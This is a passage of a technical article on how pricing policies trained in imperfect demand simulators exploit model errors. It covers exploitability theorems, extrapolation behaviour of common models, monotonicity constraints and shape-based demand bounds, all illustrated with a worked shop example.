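The definition covers only errors in transitions, meaning how the state changes, and assumes the model has the right reward for each state and action. A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. The main theorem is that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset.

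A set of policies has an open subset if it contains some randomised policy together with every policy reached by changing its probabilities slightly. The set of all randomised policies qualifies, and so does the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one. The result therefore applies to reasonable policies too. A finite list of fixed pricing rules does not qualify, and the paper constructs a set of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order. However, many training methods gradually adjust the probability of each price, so they move through an open set even if the shop finally adopts a fixed rule.

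The proof compares small changes to a policy. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises value fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some small change raises value in one model and lowers it in the other, which gives a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere in the open subset, the algebraic form of the value function implies that the two models rank all policies identically. The models are then equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

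The theorem adds less than it may seem to, because non-equivalent models already rank some policies differently. But that difference could be only that one model ranks two policies equally while the other ranks one of them higher. The theorem shows that the set must also contain a pair of policies that the two models rank in strictly opposite orders. It doesn't show how much better either model rates the policy it ranks higher.

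### The safe horizon

The paper excludes trivial reversals by adding a tolerance, *ε*. A pair of models is *ε*-exploitable only if one policy is better by more than *ε* in reality and the other is better by more than *ε* in the model. The paper then examines how far ahead a policy can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

It measures this distance with a discount factor *γ*, by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*), so a *γ* of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. If two policies change places by more than *ε* in each direction, the model must be wrong by more than *ε* about at least one of them. Lobel and Parr's bound rules this out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

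*H*(*ε*, *δ*) = ½ × [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, the safe horizon is about 3.7 steps. The formula scales rewards from 0 to 1, so an *ε* of 0.1 is a tenth of the highest possible weekly revenue. The formula cannot be improved in general, because the paper constructs two models that reach the limit. A simpler condition, an effective horizon below √(*ε*/*δ*), gives about 3.2 steps here.

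A *δ* of 0.01 is extremely hard to achieve in pricing. If weekly sales are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20, an error of only half a unit in expected sales gives a *δ* of that size. Even at 10, the shop's best-measured price, 150 weeks of data leave a standard error of about 1.6 units. An error that large gives a *δ* of about 0.03 and a safe horizon of about 2.4 weeks. An effective horizon of 13 weeks would need a *δ* below about 0.00065, which means an error in expected weekly sales of less than about one thirtieth of a unit.

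Unsupported prices can make the guarantee almost useless. The formula uses the largest error over all states and actions, so a large error at one price can determine the result, even if the policy would never choose that price. In the two-week example, the simulator predicts 60 units left after a week at a price of 18, but the shop actually has 120. The predicted and actual outcomes do not overlap, so *δ* is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + *ε*, or 1.1 weeks.

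The assumption of a known reward is a more basic problem. The designer of a robot simulator may know exactly how many points each position earns, but a firm setting prices has to estimate the sales that determine its reward. When the reward is known and only the immediate reward counts, exploitation is impossible because transitions have no effect on value. Yet the restocking shop lost money by moving from 12 to 15, even though each of its weeks was independent of the next.

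Lobel and Parr's bound allows for reward errors, and for a single step it equals the reward error. At a price of 15, the simulator overestimates the reward by 225, which is an error of 0.2 when rewards are scaled so that 1,125 equals 1. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the argument behind the safe horizon provides no guarantee for this shop, even one week ahead.

The tolerance can also exclude the losses that matter most to a firm. When the restocking shop's policy chose 15 over 14, 15 was better by only 5 in the simulator, but 14 was better by 220 in reality. An *ε*-exploitable reversal must exceed *ε* in both the simulator and reality, so this one doesn't count at any tolerance of 5 or more. The bound on value error caps the loss directly, so a firm that wants to limit its regret should check that bound as well as whether a model is *ε*-exploitable.

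### Whether training finds the reversals

The inevitability theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a training algorithm will move from the better policy to the worse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much in practice. In its examples with an effective horizon of 10, where the largest possible value is 10, one pair of models had a largest mutual reversal of 0.66 and another had 4.35. The safe-horizon argument guaranteed only that these would not exceed 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. Both pairs were found by searching through random models, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

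Ariq and Ahmad ran a more direct test on two simulated movement tasks, with 45 trained policies for each. Their learned models ranked the policies well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80, where 1 means identical order. They then trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps inside the learned models, which they kept fixed. When the models compared the old and new versions of each policy, they ranked them in the wrong order 30 per cent of the time on one task and 20 per cent on the other, and real scores fell by an average of 22 and 29 points.

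The models' predicted scores also fell on average, by about 5 and 17 points, whereas in the shop's case predicted revenue rose as real revenue fell. One policy came close to the shop's pattern, with its real score dropping from 329 to 150 while its predicted score rose from 372 to 373. The experiment is only weak evidence that exploitation is rare, because training that fails to raise the predicted score barely tests whether a policy can exploit the model's errors.

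A model's errors are also unlikely to be even. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the inevitability theorem, say that exploitation is essentially unavoidable for imperfect models but in practice is concentrated where the model is most uncertain. In the shop, that means prices above 12, where the predictions depend on the extrapolation rule.

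## How does the extrapolation rule determine which price the policy picks?

The shop's log contains only three points, the average sales at prices of 8, 10 and 12. Many curves pass through or very close to these points but can differ enormously at 20 or 40. A model's predictions at those higher prices depend on its mathematical form, which the analyst may have chosen for other reasons. The policy picked 15 when the model was a straight line, but with three other common forms it picks prices at which nobody buys.

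### What common models predict beyond their data

A decision tree splits the range of prices into intervals, called leaves, and predicts the average sales recorded in each one. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that such predictions are "not good at extrapolation". Boosted trees also predict in steps. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which fits boosted trees to hard-drive records, notes that beyond its training data a tree returns the value of the nearest leaf. In the shop, a tree therefore predicts 90 sales at 12, at 20 and at 40. Santha Kumari Amma's boosted trees have the same flat region, but the study's bounded list of prices limited how far into it a policy could set prices.

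Some trees fit a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant, so they extrapolate by continuing the slope of the last leaf. Loh, Chen and Zheng warn in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees* that linear predictions tend to have larger errors when they extrapolate, particularly when the model is wrong.

The simplest common type of neural network uses ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network, trained under idealised conditions, approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of different depths and widths, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data, where a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of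 their variation.

The network may extrapolate along the wrong straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that these networks recover a linear relationship if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted the data to some directions, errors were much larger, even though the target was still linear. A shop that charged high prices only in summer has this kind of gap in its data, so a network could extrapolate badly to high prices in winter even if demand were linear in both price and season.

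*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) separates two requirements for correct extrapolation. The model must be able to represent the true relationship, and the data must show which of the relationships it can represent is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a fifty-tooth sawtooth exactly, but if it trains on only three teeth, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven. Similarly, a ReLU network can represent the shop's true demand, which consists of straight segments. But demand bends at prices of 14 and 18, and the log stops at 12, so the data don't show the bends.

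Sigmoid units instead level off for large inputs, so a network built from them eventually becomes flat, though not necessarily at the last value in the data. Rocha and colleagues trained one on *x*² between −3 and 3, where the largest value is 9, and its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in large modern networks, are flat on one side and linear on the other, but the predictions of 14 of the 15 GELU networks they trained kept growing in both directions.

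These results apply to networks with few inputs, no limit on the output and no normalisation layers (layers that keep internal values within a fixed scale). The same paper cites experiments by Kang and colleagues on networks with many inputs, in which predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became more unusual. The constant was close to the best single prediction for the training data, which for the shop would be average sales of 100. A simulator with hundreds of inputs might therefore behave more like a tree than a line. It is unclear whether this would happen when only the price is unusual.

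With a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates its own uncertainty, the analyst sets the extrapolation rule directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts one in each leaf of a tree and shows that predictions far from the data return to the prior mean, the value assumed before seeing any data. If the shop's analyst set the prior mean to average sales, the simulator would predict about 100 units at a price far enough from those in the log, which is more than it predicts at 12. With a prior mean of zero, it would predict almost no sales there.

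Pricing analysts also use simpler formulas. With an exponential curve, *D*(*p*) = *A*e^(−*bp*), sales fall by the same percentage with each unit added to the price. With a constant-elasticity curve, *D*(*p*) = *kp*^*ε*, sales fall by roughly the same percentage with each 1 per cent added to the price. The elasticity, *ε*, is this percentage change in sales, so it is negative when demand falls as price rises. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) notes that the constant-elasticity curve projects demand to any proposed price in closed form but imposes the same price effect everywhere.

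The names of these curves are inconsistent. Many analysts call the exponential curve log-linear, because the logarithm of sales is linear in price. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) calls it semi-log and calls constant elasticity log-log, while *A Note on Optimal Product Pricing* (Schaller and Boyd, 2026) uses "log-linear" for constant elasticity. The choice of curve matters a great deal to a pricing policy, so anyone reviewing a simulator needs to see the formula, not just the curve's name.

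### Four rules and one log

To compare the rules on the shop's data, we fit the exponential and constant-elasticity curves so that both give 100 sales at a price of 10. We set their steepness from the fall in sales from 110 at a price of 8 to 90 at a price of 12. This makes *b* equal to ln(110/90)/4, or about 0.050, for the exponential curve, and *ε* equal to −ln(110/90)/ln(12/8), or about −0.49, for the constant-elasticity curve. The flat rule uses a tree with one leaf for each logged price.

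| Extrapolation rule | Fitted sales at 8, 10 and 12 | Price chosen | Predicted sales | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 110, 100, 90 | 15 | 75 | 1,125 | 900 |
| Exponential decay | 110.6, 100, 90.5 | 19.9 | 61 | 1,211 | 0 |
| Constant elasticity | 111.7, 100, 91.4 | 40 | 50 | 2,014 | 0 |
| Flat | 110, 100, 90 | 40 | 90 | 3,600 | 0 |

Fitting the two curves by least squares on logarithms instead would change the predicted revenues to about 1,207 and 2,001 but barely change the chosen prices.

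All four models fit the logged averages to within two units. With 50 weeks at each price and the same weekly variation as before, each average has a standard error of 2.8, so the shop could not reject any of the models. With many more weeks at these prices, the shop could tell that the straight line fits better than the two curves, but it could not distinguish the line from the tree, because both fit the three averages exactly.

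The predicted revenues rank the models in the wrong order. A firm that trained a policy in each simulator and adopted the one with the highest simulated revenue would choose the flat rule's policy, which sets a price more than twice the level at which real sales stop. Of the four models, only the line produces a policy that earns any real revenue.

The flat rule can also mislead the policy between logged prices. Suppose the tree places its splits halfway between them, at 9 and 11. It then predicts 100 sales at every price from 9 up to 11, so a price just under 11 appears to earn almost 1,100, more than the 1,080 at 12. The shop would really earn about 1,045 there, so even a system that could not charge more than 12 would lose about 35 a week.

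A ReLU network does not appear in the table as a separate rule, because its choice depends on the slope of its last segment. Suppose it predicts 90 sales at 12 and then loses *s* sales for each unit increase in price. Revenue is *p*(90 + 12*s* − *sp*), which is highest at

*p* = 6 + 45/*s*

as long as this lies between 12 and 40. A slope of 5 gives the straight line's price of 15. A slope of 4 gives 17.25, where the shop would really earn about 259, and a slope of 2 gives 28.50. If *s* is below about 1.3, the policy goes to 40. Three averages do not determine this slope, because a network can fit all of them and still bend close to 12. Two networks with the same fit but different random starting weights could therefore choose very different prices.

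### When simulated revenue has no highest price

The slope of revenue explains the pattern. Revenue is *pD*(*p*), and its slope is

*D*(*p*) + *pD*′(*p*) = *D*(*p*) × [1 + *ε*(*p*)]

where *D*′ is the slope of demand and *ε*(*p*) = *pD*′(*p*)/*D*(*p*) is the elasticity at price *p*. While elasticity is between −1 and 0, a higher price loses too few sales to offset the extra income per unit, so revenue rises. A policy with no costs to consider keeps raising the price until elasticity reaches −1 or the system stops it.

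At a price of 10, the line and the two curves nearly agree, with elasticities of about −0.5, but their elasticities change at different rates as price rises. On the line, elasticity is −*p*/(30 − *p*), which reaches −1 at a price of 15. On the exponential curve, it is −*bp*, which grows in magnitude in proportion to price and reaches −1 at 1/*b*, or 19.9. *A Note on Lerner Index, Cross-Elasticity and Revenue Optimization Invariants* (2014) derives the general version of the −*bp* formula for many products. On the constant-elasticity curve, elasticity is −0.49 at every price. The tree's elasticity is zero above 12.

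Revenue is 90*p* under the flat rule and *kp*^(1 + *ε*) under constant elasticity. The first grows without limit as the price rises, and so does the second whenever *ε* is between −1 and 0. In both cases, no price maximises revenue until someone imposes a maximum price, which is then the optimum. If the shop's system accepted prices up to 100, the policy would choose 100 under both rules, with predicted revenue of 9,000 under the flat rule and about 3,200 under constant elasticity. It would still choose 15 under the linear rule and 19.9 under the exponential rule.

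Even if predicted demand falls towards zero as price rises, expected revenue can keep growing unless demand eventually falls faster than 1/*p*. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) gives an example using the logit model, which predicts the probability that a customer buys. If a product's appeal falls with the logarithm of its price, this probability falls roughly as *p*^(−*α*) at high prices, where *α* measures sensitivity to price. Expected revenue then changes roughly as *p*^(1 − *α*), so profit grows without limit if *α* is less than 1. If appeal falls in proportion to the price itself, the probability falls exponentially and expected revenue eventually falls too.

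The same reasoning gives a test for any model, including those with no formula. The shop already earns 1,080 at a price of 12, so the policy will pick a price *p* over 12 if the simulator predicts more than 1,080/*p* sales there, a threshold that falls as the price rises. At 40, the threshold is 27 units. The exponential curve predicts 22, which is too few, but constant elasticity predicts 50 and the tree predicts 90. A sigmoid network that levelled off anywhere above 27 would also lead the policy to a price outside its data.

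Costs change the formula, but they do not rescue a constant-elasticity model whose elasticity is too close to zero. Schaller and Boyd solve the problem for a product whose price does not affect the sales of others. If *ε* is −1 or higher, the best price is always the upper limit. If *ε* is below −1 and a unit costs *c*, it is

*p* = *cε*/(1 + *ε*)

or the nearest limit if this lies outside the allowed range. With a unit cost of 2, an elasticity of −2 gives a price of 4 and −1.5 gives 6, but −1.1 gives 22 and −1.05 gives 42, beyond the shop's limit. Schaller and Boyd also note that own-price elasticities are typically of the order of −1, which is the region where the formula is most sensitive. An estimation error that looks unimportant in a regression output could therefore multiply the recommended price.

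### A choice at the edge of the allowed range

A policy may settle on the highest allowed price because the simulator predicts that revenue keeps rising however high the price goes. This was true of both policies that chose 40. But the highest allowed price can also be the best one available. If the shop's system capped prices at 13, the fitted line would lead the policy to choose 13, which would be correct because true revenue is 1,105 there and rises until 14. Schaller and Boyd's formula also picks a price at the limit whenever the unrestricted best price lies outside the allowed range.

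Raising the maximum price in the simulator and retraining the policy can distinguish the line from the flat rule. With the line, the policy's choice moves from 13 to 15 and stops there, while with the flat rule it always follows the maximum. The test shows whether a model has a finite best price, but not whether that price is right. The exponential curve passes because the policy chooses 19.9, well inside the range, but the shop would sell nothing at that price. An analyst who investigated only choices at the edge of the range would miss this error.

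### Pricing as though demand were linear

The shop's experience with a straight line might suggest that simple demand models are reckless. There are theoretical results in their favour, however. Cohen, Perakis and Pindyck (2020), in *A Simple Rule for Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand*, consider a firm launching a product with no sales data at all. They propose that it price as though demand were linear, which means charging

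*p* = (*P*ₘ + *c*)/2

where *P*ₘ is the maximum price, at which sales reach zero, and *c* is the unit cost. The steepness of the line affects how many units the firm should expect to sell, but it does not affect the price.

The rule applies only if the unit cost is known and constant, the firm can estimate *P*ₘ, and the firm does not need to plan the quantity in advance. The third condition excludes a shop with limited stock, because it needs a sales forecast as well as a price.

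When these conditions hold, the rule often loses little profit. Cohen and colleagues compare its profit with the most the firm could earn if it knew the true curve. If price is a quadratic function of quantity, the best profit is at most 1.2 per cent higher than the rule's when the function is convex, meaning that it flattens as quantity grows, and at most 8.9 per cent higher when it is concave, meaning that it steepens. If price falls exponentially as quantity rises, the best profit is at most 6.2 per cent higher. They also generated 100,000 random demand curves on which sales never rose with price. With zero cost, the best profit averaged less than 14 per cent above the rule's, but for curves with five or more segments the gap was about 40 per cent or more in a tenth of cases.

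For any concave demand curve, the rule earns at least half of the best profit. The best price on a concave curve is never below the rule's price, so it sells no more units than the rule's price does. It is also never above *P*ₘ, so its profit per unit is at most twice as large. The worst case is a market where every customer will pay up to *P*ₘ but no more. The rule then charges halfway between cost and *P*ₘ and earns half of the best profit.

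The rule can do worse on other demand curves. If demand has a constant elasticity of −2.5 up to a maximum price and the unit cost is very low, the best profit can be more than double the rule's profit. If a large group of customers will buy only at some price below the one the rule picks, the ratio of the best profit to the rule's profit can be arbitrarily large.

In the shop, true sales reach zero at a price of 18 and unit cost is zero, so the rule sets a price of 9. The shop would then earn 945, compared with a maximum of 1,120. This is well within the guarantee but less than the 1,080 the shop already earns at 12. The rule was designed for firms with no sales history, so it cannot be expected to improve on a good price already in the shop's log.

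The fitted line reaches zero sales at 30, so the same formula, half the maximum price, gives 15. The guarantee does not cover that choice, because it assumes that the firm knows the price at which demand reaches zero, and the shop's log contains no data on that. Cohen and colleagues found that a moderate error in *P*ₘ reduces profit only moderately, but the line's estimate is two thirds too high. An estimate of 36 or more would have led to a price of at least 18 and no sales. Separate evidence about the maximum price, from auctions, resale markets or focus groups, may therefore be more useful to a firm than another year of sales at 8, 10 and 12.

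### Linear models that keep testing new prices

A second result in favour of straight lines appears to need much weaker assumptions. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) shows that a seller who always fits a line can still converge to the optimal price even when true demand is curved.

In each stage of the method, the seller charges one price for a number of periods, then a slightly different price for the same number. The seller fits a line to the sales from that stage only and starts the next stage at the price that would be best if demand followed the line. Over the stages, the two prices move closer together, and the number of periods grows fast enough to average out the noise.

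Because the two prices are close, the line has almost the same height and slope as the true curve at the current price. Without noise, the next price is therefore approximately

*p*/2 − *D*(*p*)/(2*D*′(*p*))

The price stops changing only when *p* equals −*D*(*p*)/*D*′(*p*), the condition for maximum revenue on the true curve. Suppose demand is e^(−0.5*p*), for which the best price is 2. The formula becomes *p*/2 + 1, so a seller who starts at 4.50 moves to 3.25, then 2.63, then 2.31, halving the distance from 2 each time. The seller only needs each line to be accurate near the current price, even though no single line fits the whole curve well.

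The proof assumes that demand is smooth and strictly decreasing, that one price inside the allowed range is best, and that extreme random shocks are very rare. It also limits how sharply demand can bend by requiring ½*D*|*D*″|/(*D*′)² to be less than 1 at every allowed price, where *D* is demand and *D*′ and *D*″ are its first and second derivatives. For exponential demand, this quantity is always one half. Logit demand satisfies the condition as long as fewer than three quarters of customers buy.

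Under these assumptions, total regret over *T* periods grows no faster than √*T* multiplied by (log *T*)², so the average loss per period goes to zero. Even a seller who knows that demand is linear cannot guarantee growth slower than √*T*. In simulations over 1,000 periods, a version of the method that kept all its past data earned 89 to 97 per cent of the best possible revenue on 500 random exponential demand curves and 80 to 96 per cent on 500 random logit curves, depending on the noise level and the size of the price experiments.

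The shop does not satisfy the assumptions, because its true demand has a corner at 14. If it tested two prices just above 15, it would find that sales fall by 20 for each unit increase in price. The new line would be 360 − 20*p*, for which the best price is 9. Tests near 9 would produce the original line again and return the price to 15. Without noise, the shop would alternate between the two prices indefinitely, earning about 900 at 15 and 945 at 9, when it could have stayed at 12.

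A more basic obstacle is that the method requires the seller to keep changing prices, which is impossible with a fixed log. A shop that fits a line once and adopts the best price on that line takes only one step. That step may still help. For the seller who started at 4.50, it raises revenue from 64 to 87 per cent of the best possible. But in the shop, moving from 12 to 15 loses money, and the shop could discover the mistake only from real sales at 15.

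A seller has to vary the price somewhat to learn the demand curve, even near the best price. Rawat describes a family of linear demand curves that all cross at a price which is best for one of them, so a seller cannot tell from sales at that price which curve is true. For example, a shop that always charged 10 would sell 100 units whether demand was 200 − 10*p*, for which the best price is 10, or 150 − 5*p*, for which it is 15. Besbes and Zeevi include a second price in each stage to tell such curves apart.

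The location of the data matters as well as its variety. Besbes and Zeevi repeated an experiment with demand of e^(−0.5*p*) and a starting price of 4.50, but fitted each line to all past sales instead of the newest. After 10,000 periods, the most common price was about 2.75 instead of 2, because old sales at high prices still affected the slope. They also note that their argument needs data from around the model's current best price, which a policy lacks if its estimates come from only two fixed experimental prices. The shop's log lacks such data too, because its three fixed prices all lie below the price its model recommends.

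Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi observe in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* that assuming the wrong form of demand can bias the estimated parameters. A seller who repeatedly tests nearby prices can correct for this without finding the right formula. Besbes and Zeevi report that their main results extend, under somewhat different conditions, to sellers who fit exponential or logit curves instead of lines. The choice of formula therefore matters much less to a seller who can keep testing prices than to one with a fixed log, where it can change the chosen price from 15 to 40.

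## Does forcing demand to fall as price rises prevent the failure?

A monotonicity constraint, which requires that predicted demand never rise when price rises, would change nothing for the shop's log. It is an obvious safeguard because most shops expect to sell less when they charge more, but the straight line, the exponential curve, the constant-elasticity curve and the flat rule all satisfy it already. These four led the policy to prices of 15, 19.9, 40 and 40, respectively.

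The constraint makes a difference when noise or confounding causes a fitted curve to slope upwards.

### A rising line made flat

Suppose a different shop has charged only 11 and 12, and sold an average of 100 and 104 units a week at those prices. With 50 weeks at each price and a standard deviation of 20 in weekly sales, the difference of 4 has a standard error of 4, so it could easily be noise. A straight line through the two averages is 56 + 4*p*. At a price of 40, it predicts weekly sales of 216 and revenue of 8,640.

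Isotonic regression instead finds the set of values that never rises with price and is closest to the averages in squared error. Where a higher price has the higher average, it merges the two prices and gives both their combined average, repeating this until no violation remains. Here both prices get 102. (With 30 weeks at 11 and only 10 at 12, both would get 101.) The method gives values only at observed prices, so the analyst still has to choose how to extrapolate. If the analyst extends the last value as a flat line, the simulator predicts revenue of 4,080 at a price of 40.

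The constraint removes more than half of the imaginary revenue, but the policy still charges 40. A linear regression whose slope must not exceed zero gives the same result. The unconstrained slope is 4, so the constraint sets it to zero, and the best flat line is the overall average of 102. Whenever the constraint changes a fitted line, predicted demand stops responding to price, which is the same flat rule that gave the shop its largest false revenue.

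### Building the constraint into a model

In a linear model with several variables, the analyst has to constrain the total effect of price. Suppose the price slope is *β*₁ in winter and *β*₁ + *β*₂ in summer. Requiring *β*₁ ≤ 0 and *β*₁ + *β*₂ ≤ 0 makes demand fall with price in both seasons. Adding *β*₂ ≤ 0 would also assume that summer customers are at least as sensitive to price as winter customers, which is a separate claim.

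Boosted-tree software can reject any split on price that would give the higher-priced side a higher prediction, and can limit later splits so that no prediction on that side exceeds one on the lower-priced side. Each tree's prediction then never rises with price, so their sum doesn't either. The prediction is still flat above the highest logged price.

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) divides methods for making neural networks monotonic into those that change the architecture and those that change the training. It traces the architectural methods to Archer and Wang (1993), who restricted the signs of the weights. If price enters with negative weights, all later weights are positive, and every unit's output rises with its input, then a higher price can only lower predicted demand.

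*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out that networks built this way can't fit non-convex functions if they use the usual convex activation functions, such as ReLU. Their demand curves can become flatter as price rises but never steeper. If such a network fitted the shop's three averages exactly, the slope of its demand curve above a price of 12 could not be steeper than −5, so its simulated revenue would keep rising at least until 15. The policy would therefore charge 15 or more, whatever the random starting weights.

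Runje and Shankaranarayana solved the fitting problem in 2023 by mixing convex, concave and bounded activations within a layer. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can also approximate any monotone function by alternating activations that level off on the left with ones that level off on the right. A ReLU network with at least four layers and only non-positive weights also works. These designs can represent the bend in the shop's demand at 14, though the bend still does not appear in the log.

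In *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity*, Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues (2026) applied Runje and Shankaranarayana's layer to more than a billion rows of Walmart transaction data. Each row pairs an earlier month with a later one for the same item, and the network predicts sales in the later month from its price, stock, season, competitors' prices and other variables. When price entered at the start of the network, the predictions lost their sensitivity to it, so the researchers fed it into a constrained layer near the output. They trained and validated the model on two years of data and tested it on the following three months.

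| Model | Weighted error in predicted sales | Average error in elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Monodense network | 30.9% | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint | 35.9% | 0.42 |
| Double machine learning (regression, no constraint) | 36.1% | 0.43 |

The network beat both constrained trees and an unconstrained method, so the constraint alone does not explain its advantage. The sales test also covered only the retailer's own prices. An average elasticity error of 0.36 is large for a pricing policy. Schaller and Boyd's formula gives an optimal price of 7 for a product with a unit cost of 2 and an elasticity of −1.4, but a price of 52 if the elasticity is estimated as −1.04.

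The guarantee may also have a gap. The network receives the percentage change in price since the earlier month as a separate input, which rises with the proposed price. Predicted demand is therefore certain to fall as price rises only if the network constrains both inputs.

Methods that change the training usually add a penalty for upward slopes at a sample of points. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) found that penalties left some violations. In one run, the penalty became small at the sampled points while violations persisted on a finer grid. The paper's own training method produced no violations in ten runs and fitted the data better than a network with constrained weights. Even a short stretch where demand rises with price matters for pricing, because a policy that searches for the highest revenue may choose a price there.

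An analyst who models demand with a Gaussian process can constrain its slope directly. Weaver, Kumar and Jain (2025), in *Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve*, use the fact that the slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process. They draw random slopes at a grid of prices, allow only values of zero or less, and add them up from a starting level to get a demand curve. Every curve falls or stays level as price rises, including between the grid points. Far from the data, how fast it falls depends mainly on the process's assumed scale and smoothness.

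Weaver and colleagues tested the method in simulated live experiments, where an algorithm repeatedly drew a plausible demand curve and charged the best price for that curve. The constraint raised average profit by 9 to 13 per cent after 500 customers and by 4 to 5 per cent after 2,500. Most of the gain came when the best price was low. With ten prices to choose from, the constraint raised profit from 62 to 90 per cent of the maximum in a market with a low best price, but only from 94 to 95 per cent where the best price was high. An error in estimated demand has a larger effect on revenue at a higher price, so the unconstrained algorithm spent longer testing high prices that turned out to be bad, and a policy trained on a fixed log cannot run such tests.

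### What falling demand implies at each price

An analyst can also use the constraint without fitting a curve. The shop sold an average of 100 units at 10 and 90 at 12, so if demand never rises with price, average demand at 11 is between 90 and 100. Revenue at 11 is therefore between 990 and 1,100. Bian and colleagues bound demand at unobserved prices in this way, using the nearest observed prices on either side.

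The highest observed price is 12, so the data give no lower limit on demand at prices above it. Demand there cannot exceed 90 or be negative, so it lies between 0 and 90.

| Price | Demand | Revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 to 110 | 900 to 990 | 945 |
| 11 | 90 to 100 | 990 to 1,100 | 1,045 |
| 13 | 0 to 90 | 0 to 1,170 | 1,105 |
| 15 | 0 to 90 | 0 to 1,350 | 900 |
| 40 | 0 to 90 | 0 to 3,600 | 0 |

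This is an example of partial identification, where data and assumptions limit a quantity to an interval, and more data of the same kind cannot shrink that interval to a point. More weeks of data at prices of 10 and 12 would give better estimates of the two ends of the interval for demand at 11, but the ends would stay about 10 units apart.

The bounds are useful between logged prices. A price of 9 can earn at most 990, so it cannot beat the 1,080 that the shop earns at 12. The same calculation rules out every price from 8 to about 9.8 and from 10 to 10.8. It rules out no price above 12, because revenue there could be as high as 90*p*, which is what the flat rule predicts. Below 8, demand is at least 110, but it has no upper limit unless the shop knows how many customers there are.

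With limited stock, bounds on average demand are not enough, because expected sales also depend on how demand varies around its average. Bian and colleagues therefore assume that, for every number *d*, the probability of selling no more than *d* units never falls as price rises. They also widen each bound to allow for sampling error, so the nearest price does not always give the best bound. Suppose the shop had charged 10 for only 4 weeks and 12 for 400. Allowing two standard errors, demand would be at least 80 at a price of 10 and at least 88 at a price of 12, so the price of 12 would give the better lower limit for demand at 9.

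### Stronger assumptions about shape

Assuming that demand is convex, meaning that it falls less and less steeply as price rises, can narrow the wide intervals above 12. Convex demand never drops below the straight line through the last two averages, so the shop's demand at 15 would be between 75 and 90, and its revenue at least 1,125. A manager who accepted this assumption would be certain that 15 was better than 12. The shop would really earn only 900 at 15, because true demand bends downwards at 14 and so is not convex.

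If demand is concave, meaning it falls more steeply as price rises, the same line is an upper limit. Demand at 15 is then at most 75, and no price above 12 can earn more than 1,125. Only prices between 12 and 18 could beat 1,080. The shop's true demand is concave until it reaches zero at 18, so these limits are correct. But the three logged averages lie on a straight line, which fits either assumption, so the firm would need some other reason to choose one.

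Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, estimated the returns to schooling from US survey data. They assumed that earnings rise with schooling at a diminishing rate (concavity) and that people who chose more schooling would have earned at least as much as others at any given level. Their upper limits on the returns were substantially higher when they dropped either the diminishing rate or the second assumption.

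Pricing theorists often use two weaker assumptions. The first is that the hazard rate, −*D*′(*p*)/*D*(*p*), never falls as price rises. This rate is the proportion of remaining customers lost per unit increase in price. *Screening and Segmenting* (2024) shows that the assumption is equivalent to the logarithm of demand being concave. Elasticity is −*p* times the hazard rate, so it moves away from zero at least in proportion to price. It must eventually pass −1, where revenue stops rising. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) proves that strictly log-concave demand gives a monopolist a single best price.

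The other assumption, regularity, is weaker still. It requires revenue to be a concave function of the quantity sold, so each extra unit adds no more revenue than the one before. It excludes the curve fitted to the shop's log, which has a constant elasticity of −0.49, but allows constant elasticities of −1 or lower.

Allouah, Bahamou and Besbes (2021), in *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point*, use a lemma that turns these assumptions into bounds. Under the hazard-rate condition, the analyst draws a straight line through two observed points on a graph of the logarithm of demand. Demand is on or above that line between the points and on or below it at higher prices. Under regularity, the analyst does the same with a curve on which 1/*D* changes at a constant rate. For the shop's averages at 10 and 12, the upper limits beyond 12 are

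90 × 0.9^((*p* − 12)/2) under the hazard-rate condition

1,800/(*p* + 8) under regularity

| Assumption | Most sales at 15 | Most sales at 20 | Most sales at 40 | Highest possible revenue above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 3,600, at 40 |
| Regular | 78 | 64 | 38 | 1,500, at 40 |
| Hazard rate never falls | 77 | 59 | 21 | 1,183, at 19 |
| Concave | 75 | 50 | 0 | 1,125, at 15 |
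| True demand | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,120, at 14 |

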